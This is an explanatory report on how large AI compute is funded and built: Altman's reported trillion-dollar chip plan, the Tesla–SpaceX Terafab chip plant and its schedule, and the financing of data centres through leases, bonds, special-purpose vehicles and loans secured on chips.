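The estimate that the project could require raising $5 trillion to $7 trillion came from one unnamed person who spoke to the Journal, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*. Global chip sales in 2023 were $527 billion, and sales of chipmaking equipment were about $100 billion. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeks $7 trillion for new AI chips* noted that neither Altman nor OpenAI had confirmed the report.

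Two people briefed on Altman's meeting at TSMC's headquarters told The New York Times that he had spoken of spending $7 trillion over many years on 36 chip plants and additional data centres. At $20 billion to $43 billion each, the plants would cost between $720 billion and $1.5 trillion, so most of the money must have been for other things, mainly data centres and probably the power to run them. Some critics assumed that all of it was for chip plants. Serfaty said it would buy 300 of them, which works out at $23 billion each.

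Even if Altman wanted only 36 plants, he was probably asking for far more capacity than the present boom can use. Chiam and colleagues estimate that about 109,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers would make some 700,000 additional Rubin accelerators. At 2.8 kilowatts per accelerator, that is about 56,000 wafers per gigawatt, roughly three times the earlier estimate, which left out the other advanced chips in a rack. A plant with a capacity of 400,000 wafers a year could then supply about 7 gigawatts annually, and 36 such plants could supply about 260. By comparison, Patel expects the United States to add around 20 gigawatts in 2026. Nobody has published a list of the 36 plants, however, and some may have been memory plants or smaller ones.

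Altman didn't defend the $7 trillion figure in detail. Daniel (2024) reported in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that when critics called the proposal showmanship or warned about the water and minerals it would require, he replied on X that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why OpenAI would fail. In September 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects. She said that the world's AI infrastructure might cost trillions over several decades, while OpenAI was exploring projects worth hundreds of billions.

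This denial and the earlier reports may both be accurate if Altman meant $7 trillion as total worldwide spending. But the Journal's source described it as money the project might have to raise, and The New York Times's sources on the TSMC meeting described it as the cost of Altman's own vision. He probably used the number, but it was never a budget with named contributors.

### What the investors stood to gain

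Altman never published terms, so any account of what investors would have gained is partly guesswork. The UAE would have owned a share of a very scarce resource. It also had surplus electricity, and OpenAI discussed putting data centres there. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the country's AI minister, told The New York Times that there was a business case for such a deal.

The venture was a possible way for SoftBank to get closer to OpenAI. SoftBank had hoped to buy OpenAI shares in a sale that valued the company at $86 billion, but according to Fortune it ended up on a waiting list for a later deal. Meanwhile, Altman was encouraging investors to look at his new ventures.

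The chipmakers would have gained new plants without paying the full cost, and The New York Times reports that the plan was meant to reduce TSMC's manufacturing costs. OpenAI would have had more chips, probably at lower prices. The risk was less evenly shared than these benefits. If demand had fallen short, the UAE's funds would have been left with underused plants, while OpenAI could have bought cheap chips in the resulting glut, provided its purchase guarantee was small.

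### How TSMC and Washington responded

TSMC's executives found the proposal so absurd that they began calling Altman a "podcasting bro", one person told The New York Times. They considered even a few additional plants very risky. Thirty-six plants would have cost between 18 and 38 times what TSMC spent on all its investments in 2025. Outside money wouldn't have removed the risk, because the owners of half-empty plants would have cut prices to fill them, and TSMC would have had to cut its own. Publicly, a TSMC spokesman said the company was open to discussing expansion but was concentrating on its existing projects.

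The main problem in Washington was the source of the money. Altman told some investors that he couldn't go ahead without US approval, and he met the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, according to TechCentral. A government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks could have examined the Gulf funding. A chip start-up Altman backed had already lost its Saudi investor after such a review, according to eeNews Europe. Plants in the Gulf would also have needed US licences for advanced chipmaking equipment, because the US government had extended its export controls to much of the Middle East in October 2023.

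Officials and members of Congress worried that China could get access to the technology through the UAE. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, urged Raimondo to consider sanctions on G42 over its links to Chinese companies. Altman was considering a separate company with its own shares, and antitrust regulators might have objected if he ran both it and OpenAI, especially if it made chips only for OpenAI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department was still in talks with the UAE and the chipmakers, and the US government had not decided whether to approve the plan.

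### The turn to data centres and chip design

By then, Altman had reduced his ambitions to hundreds of billions of dollars and decided to start with data centres in the United States. That September he took a study called *Infrastructure Is Destiny* to the White House. It proposed data centres that would each cost $100 billion, hold 2 million AI chips and use 5 gigawatts. That is $20 billion per gigawatt, far below today's $35 billion to $50 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that the head of the power company Constellation Energy had heard Altman wanted five to seven of these sites.

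A data centre suited OpenAI better than a chip plant. It can open in stages, and another AI company can rent any capacity OpenAI can't use. OpenAI also needed data centres no matter who made the chips.

In October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plans for chip plants "for now" because of the cost and time. OpenAI was working with Broadcom on the inference chip that became Jalapeño, with a team of about 20 people led by former Google TPU engineers. Through Broadcom, it had also secured manufacturing capacity at TSMC for 2026. OpenAI had returned to something close to the original Tigris, a custom chip similar to a TPU, but the project was now inside OpenAI and needed no Gulf money or new plant.

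Altman returned to Asia in autumn 2025 as a customer. He reportedly met TSMC and Foxconn about supplies, and OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix, which planned to increase their memory production, according to Sun (2025). Asked in a Stratechery interview that October whether chip manufacturing needed to expand beyond TSMC, perhaps with Intel, he answered, "I would like TSMC to just build more capacity." He expected OpenAI's future revenue to pay for its infrastructure deals and said OpenAI would help its partners with financing until then. He left plant building to others, and the most ambitious attempt now is Tesla and SpaceX's Terafab.

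## Terafab, the chip plant planned by Tesla and SpaceX

Terafab is a project by two of Elon Musk's companies, the carmaker Tesla and the rocket maker SpaceX, to make AI chips in Texas. The chips would go into Tesla's cars and robots and into data centres for SpaceX, which also owns SpaceXAI. The long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power. As of early December 2026, Terafab had not made any chips. Tesla is building a research plant near Austin and SpaceX has announced a $16.8 billion first phase for the main plant, but very little of the plan is binding.

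### The partners and the two sites

When Musk presented Terafab in March 2026, he argued that chipmakers were expanding too slowly for his companies. "We either build the TeraFab, or we don't have the chips," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project to make chips, memory*. The project's reported cost at the time was $20 billion.

Intel joined in April and is the only partner that already makes advanced chips. Terafab is expected to use 14A, Intel's next-generation manufacturing process, which Musk thinks will be fairly mature by the time the plant needs it (Blockport's *SpaceX S-1 Says Terafab May Make GPUs as AI Demand Rises*). The project also needs people who have run such a process. In June Tesla hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 17 years in manufacturing at Intel, as a director of the project.

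Tesla broke ground on the research plant in April, next to its car factory outside Austin. The main site is in Grimes County, about 70 miles northwest of Houston. In August, the Texas governor's office said the first phase there would cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs (*Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). The finished plant would cover 100 million square feet, about ten times the floor area of Tesla's Austin factory, according to Fortune (2026).

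The companies have published no contract dividing the costs or the chips between them. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that it had only a "general framework" with Tesla, and that Tesla and Intel were free to leave. Electrek (2026) found no disclosed financial terms and no agreement on who would own the technology. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Intel reaffirmed the 14A deal in October, but Intel hasn't published the terms either.

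### Every step on one campus

Terafab would make and package processors and memory on one campus. It would also make its own masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. Changing a chip's design normally requires new masks. Musk wants his engineers to make a chip, test it, correct the masks and print the next version without sending anything to another site.

Terafab is meant to cut the design cycle from six to nine months down to a few weeks, according to a report by The Information cited in World Journal's *馬斯克晶圓雄心 傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*. Saving transport time alone can't achieve that, because an advanced wafer typically spends two or three months inside the plant. Terafab would also have to rush small batches past the normal queue, or test simple circuits with few layers. A research plant can do both, since it doesn't need to keep every machine busy. Tesla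 and SpaceX plan to make and test about ten designs a year there, according to IT之家's *马斯克半导体工厂 Terafab 规划曝光，存储芯片产能直接对标三星*. That averages one every five weeks, although several could be in progress at once.

Fast revisions matter less at the main plant, where the aim is to make the same chip millions of times with few faults. Processors and memory are also made by different processes, so they can share only some of the machines. A long power failure could stop production of both.

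### How far a million wafers a month would go

Musk estimated in March that the world was producing about 20 gigawatts of AI compute a year, roughly 2% of the terawatt his companies would eventually need annually. The research firm Gartner puts all existing AI data-centre capacity at about 44 gigawatts, so each year's terawatt of chips would be almost 23 times that. Musk concedes that the United States couldn't power so many chips on the ground. He wants to put about 80% of Terafab's output into solar-powered satellites, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk is bringing in Tesla, SpaceX, xAI together for his semiconductor* (2026).

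Nikkei reported in November that Terafab had given equipment suppliers a target of one million wafers a month by 2032, with 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for processors. The memory share alone would match Samsung's current DRAM capacity, which IT之家 puts at 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month.

Even this would probably fall far short of a terawatt. Terafab would make 3.6 million processor wafers a year. At the earlier estimate of 56,000 advanced wafers per gigawatt of Rubin systems, that would be enough for about 64 gigawatts. If Terafab made only the main processors, which need 17,000 wafers per gigawatt, it would be enough for about 210 gigawatts, but memory would then be the tighter limit. If each memory wafer yields 350 good dies, which is a rough guess, 8.4 million wafers would supply about 2.9 billion dies. A gigawatt of Rubin accelerators needs 34 million, so the memory would be enough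 for about 86 gigawatts.

Terafab would therefore reach less than a tenth of its goal, though that would still be three or four times Musk's estimate of current world output. Chips that draw more power would bring the total closer to a terawatt, and Musk wants the satellite chips to run hotter than ordinary ones. But a chip that draws twice the power to do the same computing counts twice towards a target measured in watts.

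### The timetable

On SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October, Musk said the Austin plant should make its first test chip around the second quarter of 2027. Volume production in Grimes County would follow in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the schedule highly aspirational and said it had "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026).

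The date for the test chip looks doubtful. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*, SemiAnalysis expects the Austin building to be ready only in the second half of 2027 and thinks Tesla will then need six months to install its equipment. Experiments on wafers would start in 2028. Tesla could install some machines before the building is complete, but if SemiAnalysis is right, the team would have only a few months to learn from the research plant before volume production was due.

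TSMC expects its newly announced plant in Tainan to reach volume production within about a year and a half, so late 2028 isn't impossible for a building started in 2026. However, TSMC will use a process it already runs at high volume, while Terafab's new workforce will have to learn a new one.

SpaceX's tax filings also show a slower expansion than the target of a million wafers implies. In its application to Texas, reproduced in the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), SpaceX proposed up to four phases and said it would decide after each one whether to build the next. Construction of the second phase would run from 2029 to 2031. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors (2026), lists the property values that SpaceX expects each year. They rise from $40 million in 2026 to $4.2 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion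 in 2029, while the values for the third and fourth phases don't peak until 2035 and 2037.

Under the plans SpaceX filed, Terafab would have at most two of its four phases complete in 2032, when it's supposed to match Samsung in memory and also make 300,000 processor wafers a month. But taxable value is only a rough guide to construction, and SpaceX may have sped up its plans since it filed.

### EUV machines and the fallback plans

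The Terafab team told ASML in summer 2026 that it might need up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030, according to The Information. That number fits the wafer target. If each processor wafer passes through an EUV machine 25 times and each memory wafer five times, which are both rough guesses, a million wafers a month in the planned mix would need 11 million exposures. A machine that processes 230 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time makes about 118,000 exposures a month, so Terafab would need about 94 machines.

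At $400 million each, 100 machines would cost $40 billion, more than twice the budget for the first phase. That price may be too high, but even at ASML's recent average of about €240 million, the order would come to €24 billion. The first-phase budget is about €15 billion, by the conversion in TecnoAndroid's *Terafab valuta 100 macchine EUV da ASML*. These figures show that the spending SpaceX has announced would cover only a fraction of the cost of its 2032 target. They don't show that the first-phase budget is too small, because that phase wouldn't need all 100 machines.

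Terafab would also need about a quarter of ASML's output over the four years, if ASML expands as planned until 2028 and then stays at that rate. ASML's internal forecasts included little of this demand because people at the company thought Musk's goals were too ambitious. ASML doesn't want to expand for an order that may never come, but Terafab can't keep to its schedule unless ASML prepares for the order early.

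Reports differ on how deliveries are going. Musk thanked ASML and other suppliers in October for speeding them up, but The Information reports that delivery of at least one EUV machine has slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027. The journalist Tim Culpan earlier put the first machine's delivery in mid-2027. These accounts may concern different machines, and Terafab could be higher in the queue than a new customer normally is and still get a machine late. A delay of a few months would do little harm if the Austin building isn't ready for the machine.

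Tesla and SpaceX are looking for other ways to get chips in case Terafab runs late. Tesla could have Intel make its custom chips in Intel's own plants, which would avoid the wait for a new building but still depend on 14A or another Intel process. Musk confirmed in October that he was also discussing a partnership with TSMC (Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026)). He denied that TSMC would take over Terafab, and suggested a "sublease" of cleanroom space. TSMC would gain little from teaching its manufacturing process to a future competitor, and The Information reports that Terafab also sought a licence for that process but is unlikely to get one.

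### How much Terafab could cost

The published figures for Terafab cover different things, and most are plans instead of contracts.

| Figure | Amount | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March reports | $20 billion | A plant near Austin | Overtaken by later plans |
| Texas application | $55–119 billion | Up to four phases | Plan; SpaceX decides phase by phase |
| First phase | $16.8 billion | Start of the Grimes County plant | Announced |
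| County agreement | $5 billion by the end of 2030 | Minimum investment | Signed, with a right to leave |
| EUV machines | about $40 billion | Up to 100 machines to 2030 | Reported talks |

The $119 billion at the top of SpaceX's range probably wouldn't pay for a million wafers a month. If an advanced plant processes 400,000 wafers a year, as in the earlier example, Terafab would need the equivalent of nine just for processors. At $20 billion to $43 billion each, they would cost $180 billion to $390 billion, and memory production on Samsung's scale would add to that. Building on one campus might save some money, but it would have to save more than $60 billion, even before counting memory, to bring the total down to $119 billion. SpaceX told Texas that long-term expansion could cost much more than its range.

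capefearadvisors uses the same $55 billion to $119 billion in its estimates, so its total isn't an independent check on SpaceX's figures. Its more useful finding is how little SpaceX has to spend. Under the agreement with Grimes County, SpaceX has to invest $5 billion by the end of 2030, but a safe-harbour clause lowers the real minimum to $4.5 billion. It can also leave at any time on 30 days' notice if it repays up to three years of forgiven property taxes, less the payments it has already made to the county. Leaving is cheap now because there is almost nothing on the site to tax, but it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars once the campus was complete.

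### Who pays

SpaceX is the sole parent of the company that applied for the Texas tax breaks, and its finance chief signed the county agreement. SpaceX went public in June and raised $86 billion by selling shares within three weeks, then sold $25 billion of bonds. According to capefearadvisors, this left it with roughly $105 billion in cash, and it had promised to keep at least $25 billion of that in reserve. The rest could cover the first phase, but not the whole plan together with SpaceX's other projects.

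Neither company has said how much Tesla will contribute to the plant in Grimes County. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July that capital spending would grow for two or three years, partly because of the chip plant (CFO Dive). Tesla's spending on plants and equipment had already risen 142% in a year to nearly $6 billion a quarter, and its free cash flow was negative. Tesla has also reported buying equipment for the Austin site (S&P Global).

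Texas has given SpaceX a $30 million grant, and the eight applications for relief from school property taxes are worth about $1.66 billion through 2046. SpaceX told the state that it would probably build elsewhere without that relief, and named Arizona as a competitor. Its application supports that claim with confidential documents, so outsiders can't check it. Grimes County also waived all its property tax in return for $10 million upfront and then $20 million a year.

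### How investors have responded

Investors placed $89 billion of orders for SpaceX's $25 billion of bonds, but that doesn't necessarily show support for Terafab, because SpaceX also has a launch business, a satellite internet service and AI data centres. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026) had reported in May that the plant could cost more than the $75 billion SpaceX then hoped to raise from its share sale.

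capefearadvisors argues that lenders and shareholders are valuing Terafab in opposite ways. The credit-rating agencies take comfort from SpaceX's ability to postpone spending, including on the plant. Share valuations count on AI revenue that would need far more chips, but none of the published models it examined includes the cost of the plant. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on the share sale, forecast about $322 billion of AI revenue for SpaceX in 2030. To earn that, SpaceX would need most of the chips running by 2029, when its own filings show only the first phase of Terafab in place.

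The argument is strong if SpaceX depends on its own chips for that growth. SpaceX could instead buy more chips from Nvidia, which would change the margins in those models but not necessarily the revenue. Shareholders can't value Terafab until SpaceX discloses what its chips would cost and who would buy them.

### The case for building it

Musk's main argument for Terafab is that his companies can't rely on others for chips, and the expected delay of Tesla's next processor, AI5, is some evidence for this. TecnoAndroid reports that AI5 will probably miss its target of volume production in 2027, largely because Tesla's design partner gave its limited capacity at TSMC to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google.

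Musk also has several advantages that Altman lacked in 2024. SpaceX has money and land, Intel has a manufacturing process and trained engineers, and SpaceX and Tesla could use many kinds of chips themselves. A plant for their own use doesn't need orders from rivals, and the two companies could bear the cost of some idle capacity more easily than a foundry could.

Demand is the weak point in this argument. Musk roughly guesses that SpaceX would use three times as much of Terafab's output as Tesla (Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Consume Three Times More Terafab AI Compute* (2026)), mostly in orbit. SpaceX warned investors that orbital data centres rely on unproven technology and might not become commercially viable (Wang, 2026). If the orbital data centres fail, Terafab would have to find other customers for most of its chips, and those customers would compare it with TSMC and Samsung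 on price and yield.

Equipment suppliers in Japan and South Korea are negotiating with Terafab, but Hsiao (2026) reports in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* that suppliers and analysts doubt the schedule and the demand. Electrek finds the timing suspicious because Musk announced Terafab two months before SpaceX published a prospectus that featured the project prominently. A wish to attract investors would explain the size of the announcement better than it explains the construction in Austin, which requires actual spending.

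A cheaper alternative would be for SpaceX to prepay Intel, Samsung or TSMC for extra capacity and let their engineers run it. SpaceX would have less control over the design cycle, and TSMC might still refuse, but SpaceX wouldn't have to learn to make processors and memory at the same time. The fallback plan with Intel is already a step toward this.

### SpaceX's need for Nvidia chips until then

Musk's companies will need huge numbers of chips before Terafab can supply any. In October he expected them to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of compute running by the end of 2026 and to add another 10 in 2027, for a total of about 13. He also plans to have a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs running by the end of June. At 2.8 kilowatts per accelerator, it would use about 1.2 gigawatts, or about an eighth of the planned increase.

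The 13 gigawatts are a target, not contracted capacity. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 have a combined capacity of about 1.25 gigawatts, according to figures from Anthropic and Epoch AI, so even the target for the end of 2026 requires a good deal more capacity or a broader way of counting power. At $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, 10 more gigawatts would cost $350 billion to $500 billion. SpaceX could lease or borrow to spread out the payments, and Anthropic's rent would help cover them, but the total would still be many times SpaceX's cash and more than 20 times the cost of Terafab's first phase.

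SpaceX said in its prospectus that it would continue to buy a significant portion of its computing hardware from other companies, and that it had no long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers. Its compute over the next two years therefore depends much more on orders from Nvidia than on anything it builds in Grimes County.

### Milestones to watch

A signed licence for Intel's 14A process would be the first strong sign that Terafab can become a volume plant. Firm EUV orders would be another, especially if ASML added them to its production forecasts. SpaceX can leave the county agreement before 1 June 2027 without making that year's $20 million payment, but the sum is too small for its decision to show much about its intentions.

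The test chip due around the middle of 2027 will contain SRAM, a simple, repetitive memory circuit that chipmakers use to find faults in a new process. A working chip would show that the Austin team can run its machines, but not that Terafab can make large 14A processors with a good yield or stack memory for them. It also wouldn't necessarily show that the team can use EUV lithography, since older machines can print a basic SRAM chip without it.

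Musk's timetable requires Terafab to produce finished chips in Grimes County by the end of 2028, in volume and at a yield it could compare with Intel's. If SpaceX has installed only a few billion dollars of equipment by then, as it predicts in its tax filings, the plant may be making chips, but its output can't be close to what Musk has described. SpaceX's decision on the second phase, due around 2029, will show whether the first phase worked well enough for the company to spend its own money on another.

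## Leases, bonds and loans for very large capacity

A complete gigawatt of capacity costs $35 billion to $50 billion, and each leading developer wants several gigawatts. SpaceX leases many of its Nvidia chips instead of buying them, despite its huge share and bond sales this year. The companies that supply capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic borrow much of the money for it.

### Why developers can't borrow cheaply

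A lender earns the same interest however much a developer's revenue grows, but it can lose the whole loan if the developer fails. Lenders therefore prefer borrowers that can repay from existing profits. *"Schulden-Inferno" im KI-Rausch* (Kurschat, 2026) reports that OpenAI has forecast annual revenue of more than $280 billion by 2030 but will need outside money until then. Such a forecast appeals more to shareholders than to lenders, because shareholders would own part of a much bigger company.

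Lenders also consider what they could seize and sell after a default. A data-centre building can last for decades and a loan against it may run for 20 years, but nobody can be confident that a young developer will pay rent for that long. If the developer stops paying, the owner has to find another tenant that needs hundreds of megawatts there. Chips are easier to move but lose value much faster, so a lender wants its money back within a few years. Both risks raise the interest rate. On a $50 billion site paid for entirely with debt, each extra percentage point adds $500 million a year in interest.

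Most large deals reduce the rate by giving the lender a claim on a stronger company or on particular assets.

| Instrument | Who owns the asset | Who owes the debt | What secures it | Who loses on default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity round | Developer | Nobody | Nothing | Shareholders |
| Hyperscaler's cash and bonds | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | No particular asset; its general credit | Its shareholders, then bondholders |
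| Long lease | Landlord | Landlord | The building and the rent | Landlord, then its lenders |
| Special-purpose vehicle | The vehicle or a joint venture | The vehicle | The assets, the rent and sometimes a guarantee | The vehicle's owners and any guarantor, then lenders |
| Loan secured on chips | Usually a cloud company's subsidiary | The subsidiary, often with its parent's guarantee | The chips and a customer's contract | Cloud company, then lenders |
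| Chip lease | Finance company | Finance company | The chips and the lease payments | Its investors, then lenders |

### Selling shares

Shareholders can't demand their money back, so equity suits a company with large losses. But if a developer paid for all its compute this way, its existing owners would have to give up much of the company. In early 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $730 billion before the new investment, according to Tom's Hardware. At that price, raising $50 billion for one site would have given new investors about 6% of the company, and raising $500 billion for ten would have given them about 40%. It makes more sense for a developer to use equity for its losses and deposits, and debt for buildings and chips.

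### Hyperscalers' cash and bonds

Hyperscalers can pay for compute with money from older businesses such as advertising, retail and software. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, including $220 billion by Amazon. Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, to $170 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity to it late.

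This spending now exceeds the cash that most of them generate from operations. Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of about minus $45 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

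The companies fill the gap partly by selling bonds. Together with Oracle, the four sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Rating agencies see a fairly low risk of default on investment-grade bonds. Bank of America thinks the hyperscalers' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

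A developer that rents from a hyperscaler benefits from the hyperscaler's good credit. If the developer stops paying, the hyperscaler still owes its bondholders, and the hyperscaler's shareholders bear the loss first. Rating agencies are beginning to worry even about hyperscalers. The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* reports that in late October S&P lowered the outlook on Meta's AA- rating to negative because Meta has fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI. A negative outlook means that S&P may cut the rating.

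### OpenAI's attempt to own its data centres

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a programme of American data centres. OpenAI's staff then searched the country for sites of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Executives considered turning Stargate into a separate company that would raise money, build data centres and lease them to OpenAI. But OpenAI found it would have to pay a significant premium to borrow on its own. Lenders offered much better terms if a tenant with stronger credit, such as Oracle, signed the lease, according to a report by The Information that Tom's Hardware summarised.

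Lenders care who signs the lease because the landlord repays them out of the rent. If OpenAI signs, repayment depends on a company with large losses. If Oracle signs instead and sells the compute to OpenAI, Oracle owes the rent even if OpenAI doesn't pay. In July 2025 the two companies announced plans for another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, and they reportedly agreed to share any cost overruns and savings. At the usual cost per gigawatt, that capacity would come to $158 billion to $225 billion. If it were financed entirely with debt, an interest rate one percentage point lower would save about $2 billion a year.

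OpenAI still hoped to build and own a one-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, but SoftBank, its other main partner in Stargate, also wanted to own it. OpenAI's negotiators went to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to discuss the site with SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son. In January 2026 the companies announced a compromise in which each invested $500 million in SoftBank's SB Energy. SB Energy would build and operate the site, and the SoftBank side would own it. OpenAI would decide how to group the chips, cool them and supply them with power.

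OpenAI thus got the control that matters most for running its models, for about 1% of the cost of a complete gigawatt site. It gave up any gain from owning the site, and SB Energy took on raising the rest of the money. For the much larger campus in Ohio, OpenAI signed the lease itself, but Nvidia guarantees part of the payments.

Lenders bear some risk even when the tenant is very strong, because the landlord has to finish the building before it can collect rent. CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer bond investors large concessions in September 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

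### How Oracle pays for its OpenAI contract

OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing capacity from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027 (ServerNews, *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, 2026). That averages $60 billion a year, almost as much as Oracle's total revenue of $67 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion order backlog, according to Schmal's *Oracle-Aktie trotz Rating-Klatsche im Plus* (2026).

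Oracle has to pay for most of the equipment before it receives this money. In fiscal 2026, its operations generated $32 billion and it invested $55.7 billion (IBTimes UK, *Oracle Stock Under Pressure From Existing $125B Debt*). It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity that year. Investors were still eager in September 2025, when they placed $88 billion of orders for an $18 billion bond sale (*Oracle-Aktie im Visier*). Between June and August 2026, Oracle sold another $20 billion of shares.

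By then lenders had become warier. In July S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Teleborsa's *Oracle declassata a "BBB-" da S&P per aumento del rischio* (2026) lists higher investment needs, an uncertain path to profitability and dependence on a few customers among the agency's reasons. S&P expected Oracle to invest $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, about $42 billion more than its operations could fund.

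On 28 October Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional capital through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. Five days later it raised the whole amount by selling shares and notes. It sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous close, according to Business Standard's *Oracle raises $20 billion through stock and bond sales*. The notes are due between 2029 and 2046 and pay interest of 7% to 8.65%. After costs, the shares brought in about $9.9 billion and the notes about $10 billion (EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026)).

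Oracle's longest notes paid 3.35 percentage points more than US government bonds, which The Daily Upside compares to typical yields on junk debt. Orders for the notes peaked at $38 billion, so Oracle could still borrow easily at that price. Moody's and Fitch kept their ratings at Baa2 and BBB, both one step above S&P's, but Moody's outlook is negative (Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026)). Oracle's shares closed at $101.17 on 20 November, about 12.8% below what buyers had paid that month, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026).

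That same day Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract. The claim is plausible for the current fiscal year. Oracle held more than $37 billion in cash and securities before the November sales, according to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). It then raised $20 billion, which gave it about $57 billion to cover the $42 billion shortfall S&P expected. It had already paid part of that shortfall.

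The plan that Oracle calls "fully funded" relies partly on supplier credit, advance payments from customers and customers bringing their own hardware, so Oracle doesn't have all the cash in hand. Oracle says that the supplier credit is in place and that any further talks with vendors are optional (CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*). It doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, so it will depend on OpenAI and other customers paying on time while construction continues.

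OpenAI's campus in Abilene is nearly complete, and Oracle has the permits for its next gigawatt-scale site, in Shackelford County, Texas. If OpenAI can't pay for this capacity, Oracle will still owe its own lenders and landlords. Lenders wanted Oracle on the lease in 2025 because of its good credit, but Oracle has weakened that credit by building so much for one customer.

### Meta's Hyperion campus and its special-purpose vehicle

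Companies can also put the borrowing in a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own assets and owe the debt raised against them. Meta used this structure for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. *The Clocks on One Building* (Perera, 2026) reports that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Construction and long-lived equipment such as cooling will cost about $27 billion. In October 2025 a vehicle called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of notes to finance the campus. Pimco, a large bond investor, bought about $18 billion of them.

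Meta will lease the campus from 2029. It is committing to only four years at first, but can extend the lease to 20. The final payment on the notes is due in 2049. To protect the noteholders, Meta gave a residual-value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta must pay the difference, provided the contract's other conditions are met. The guaranteed amount starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

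S&P rated the notes A+, one step below Meta itself, because it concluded that the guarantee would cover their repayment in most plausible cases where Meta left. Noteholders could still lose money if the guarantee's conditions are breached, or if the campus loses value after the guarantee ends, when some of the debt may still be outstanding.

Meta doesn't include the venture's debt on its balance sheet. Accounting rules require it to do so only if it controls the decisions that most affect the venture's results and has a significant financial stake in those results. Meta says it doesn't control the most important of these decisions, such as finding new tenants and selling the buildings. Its reported debt is lower as a result, but the guarantee leaves it with much of the risk that the campus will lose value.

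The Hyperion notes pay 6.58% interest. They rose to 110 cents on the dollar soon after the sale but had fallen to 94.4 cents by September 2026, according to Protos' *Meta’s AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared*. In July a similar vehicle sold $12.5 billion of notes for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas, at a yield of about 7.5%. Investors ordered only 1.6 times the amount on offer, The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre* reports.

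Perera found that Meta has the same four-year lease at El Paso, with options to extend and a guarantee. IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt* therefore overstates the security for the El Paso notes by describing it as 20 years of rent. OpenAI could set up such a vehicle too, but investors would value its guarantee much less than Meta's.

### CoreWeave's loans secured on chips

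All three major agencies rate the neocloud CoreWeave as junk, and in late November its unsecured bonds due in 2032 yielded about 16.7%, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. Yet it sought the $4.3 billion loan at only 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, or 7% to 7.5% in total. At 16.7%, the loan would cost CoreWeave about $400 million more in the first year.

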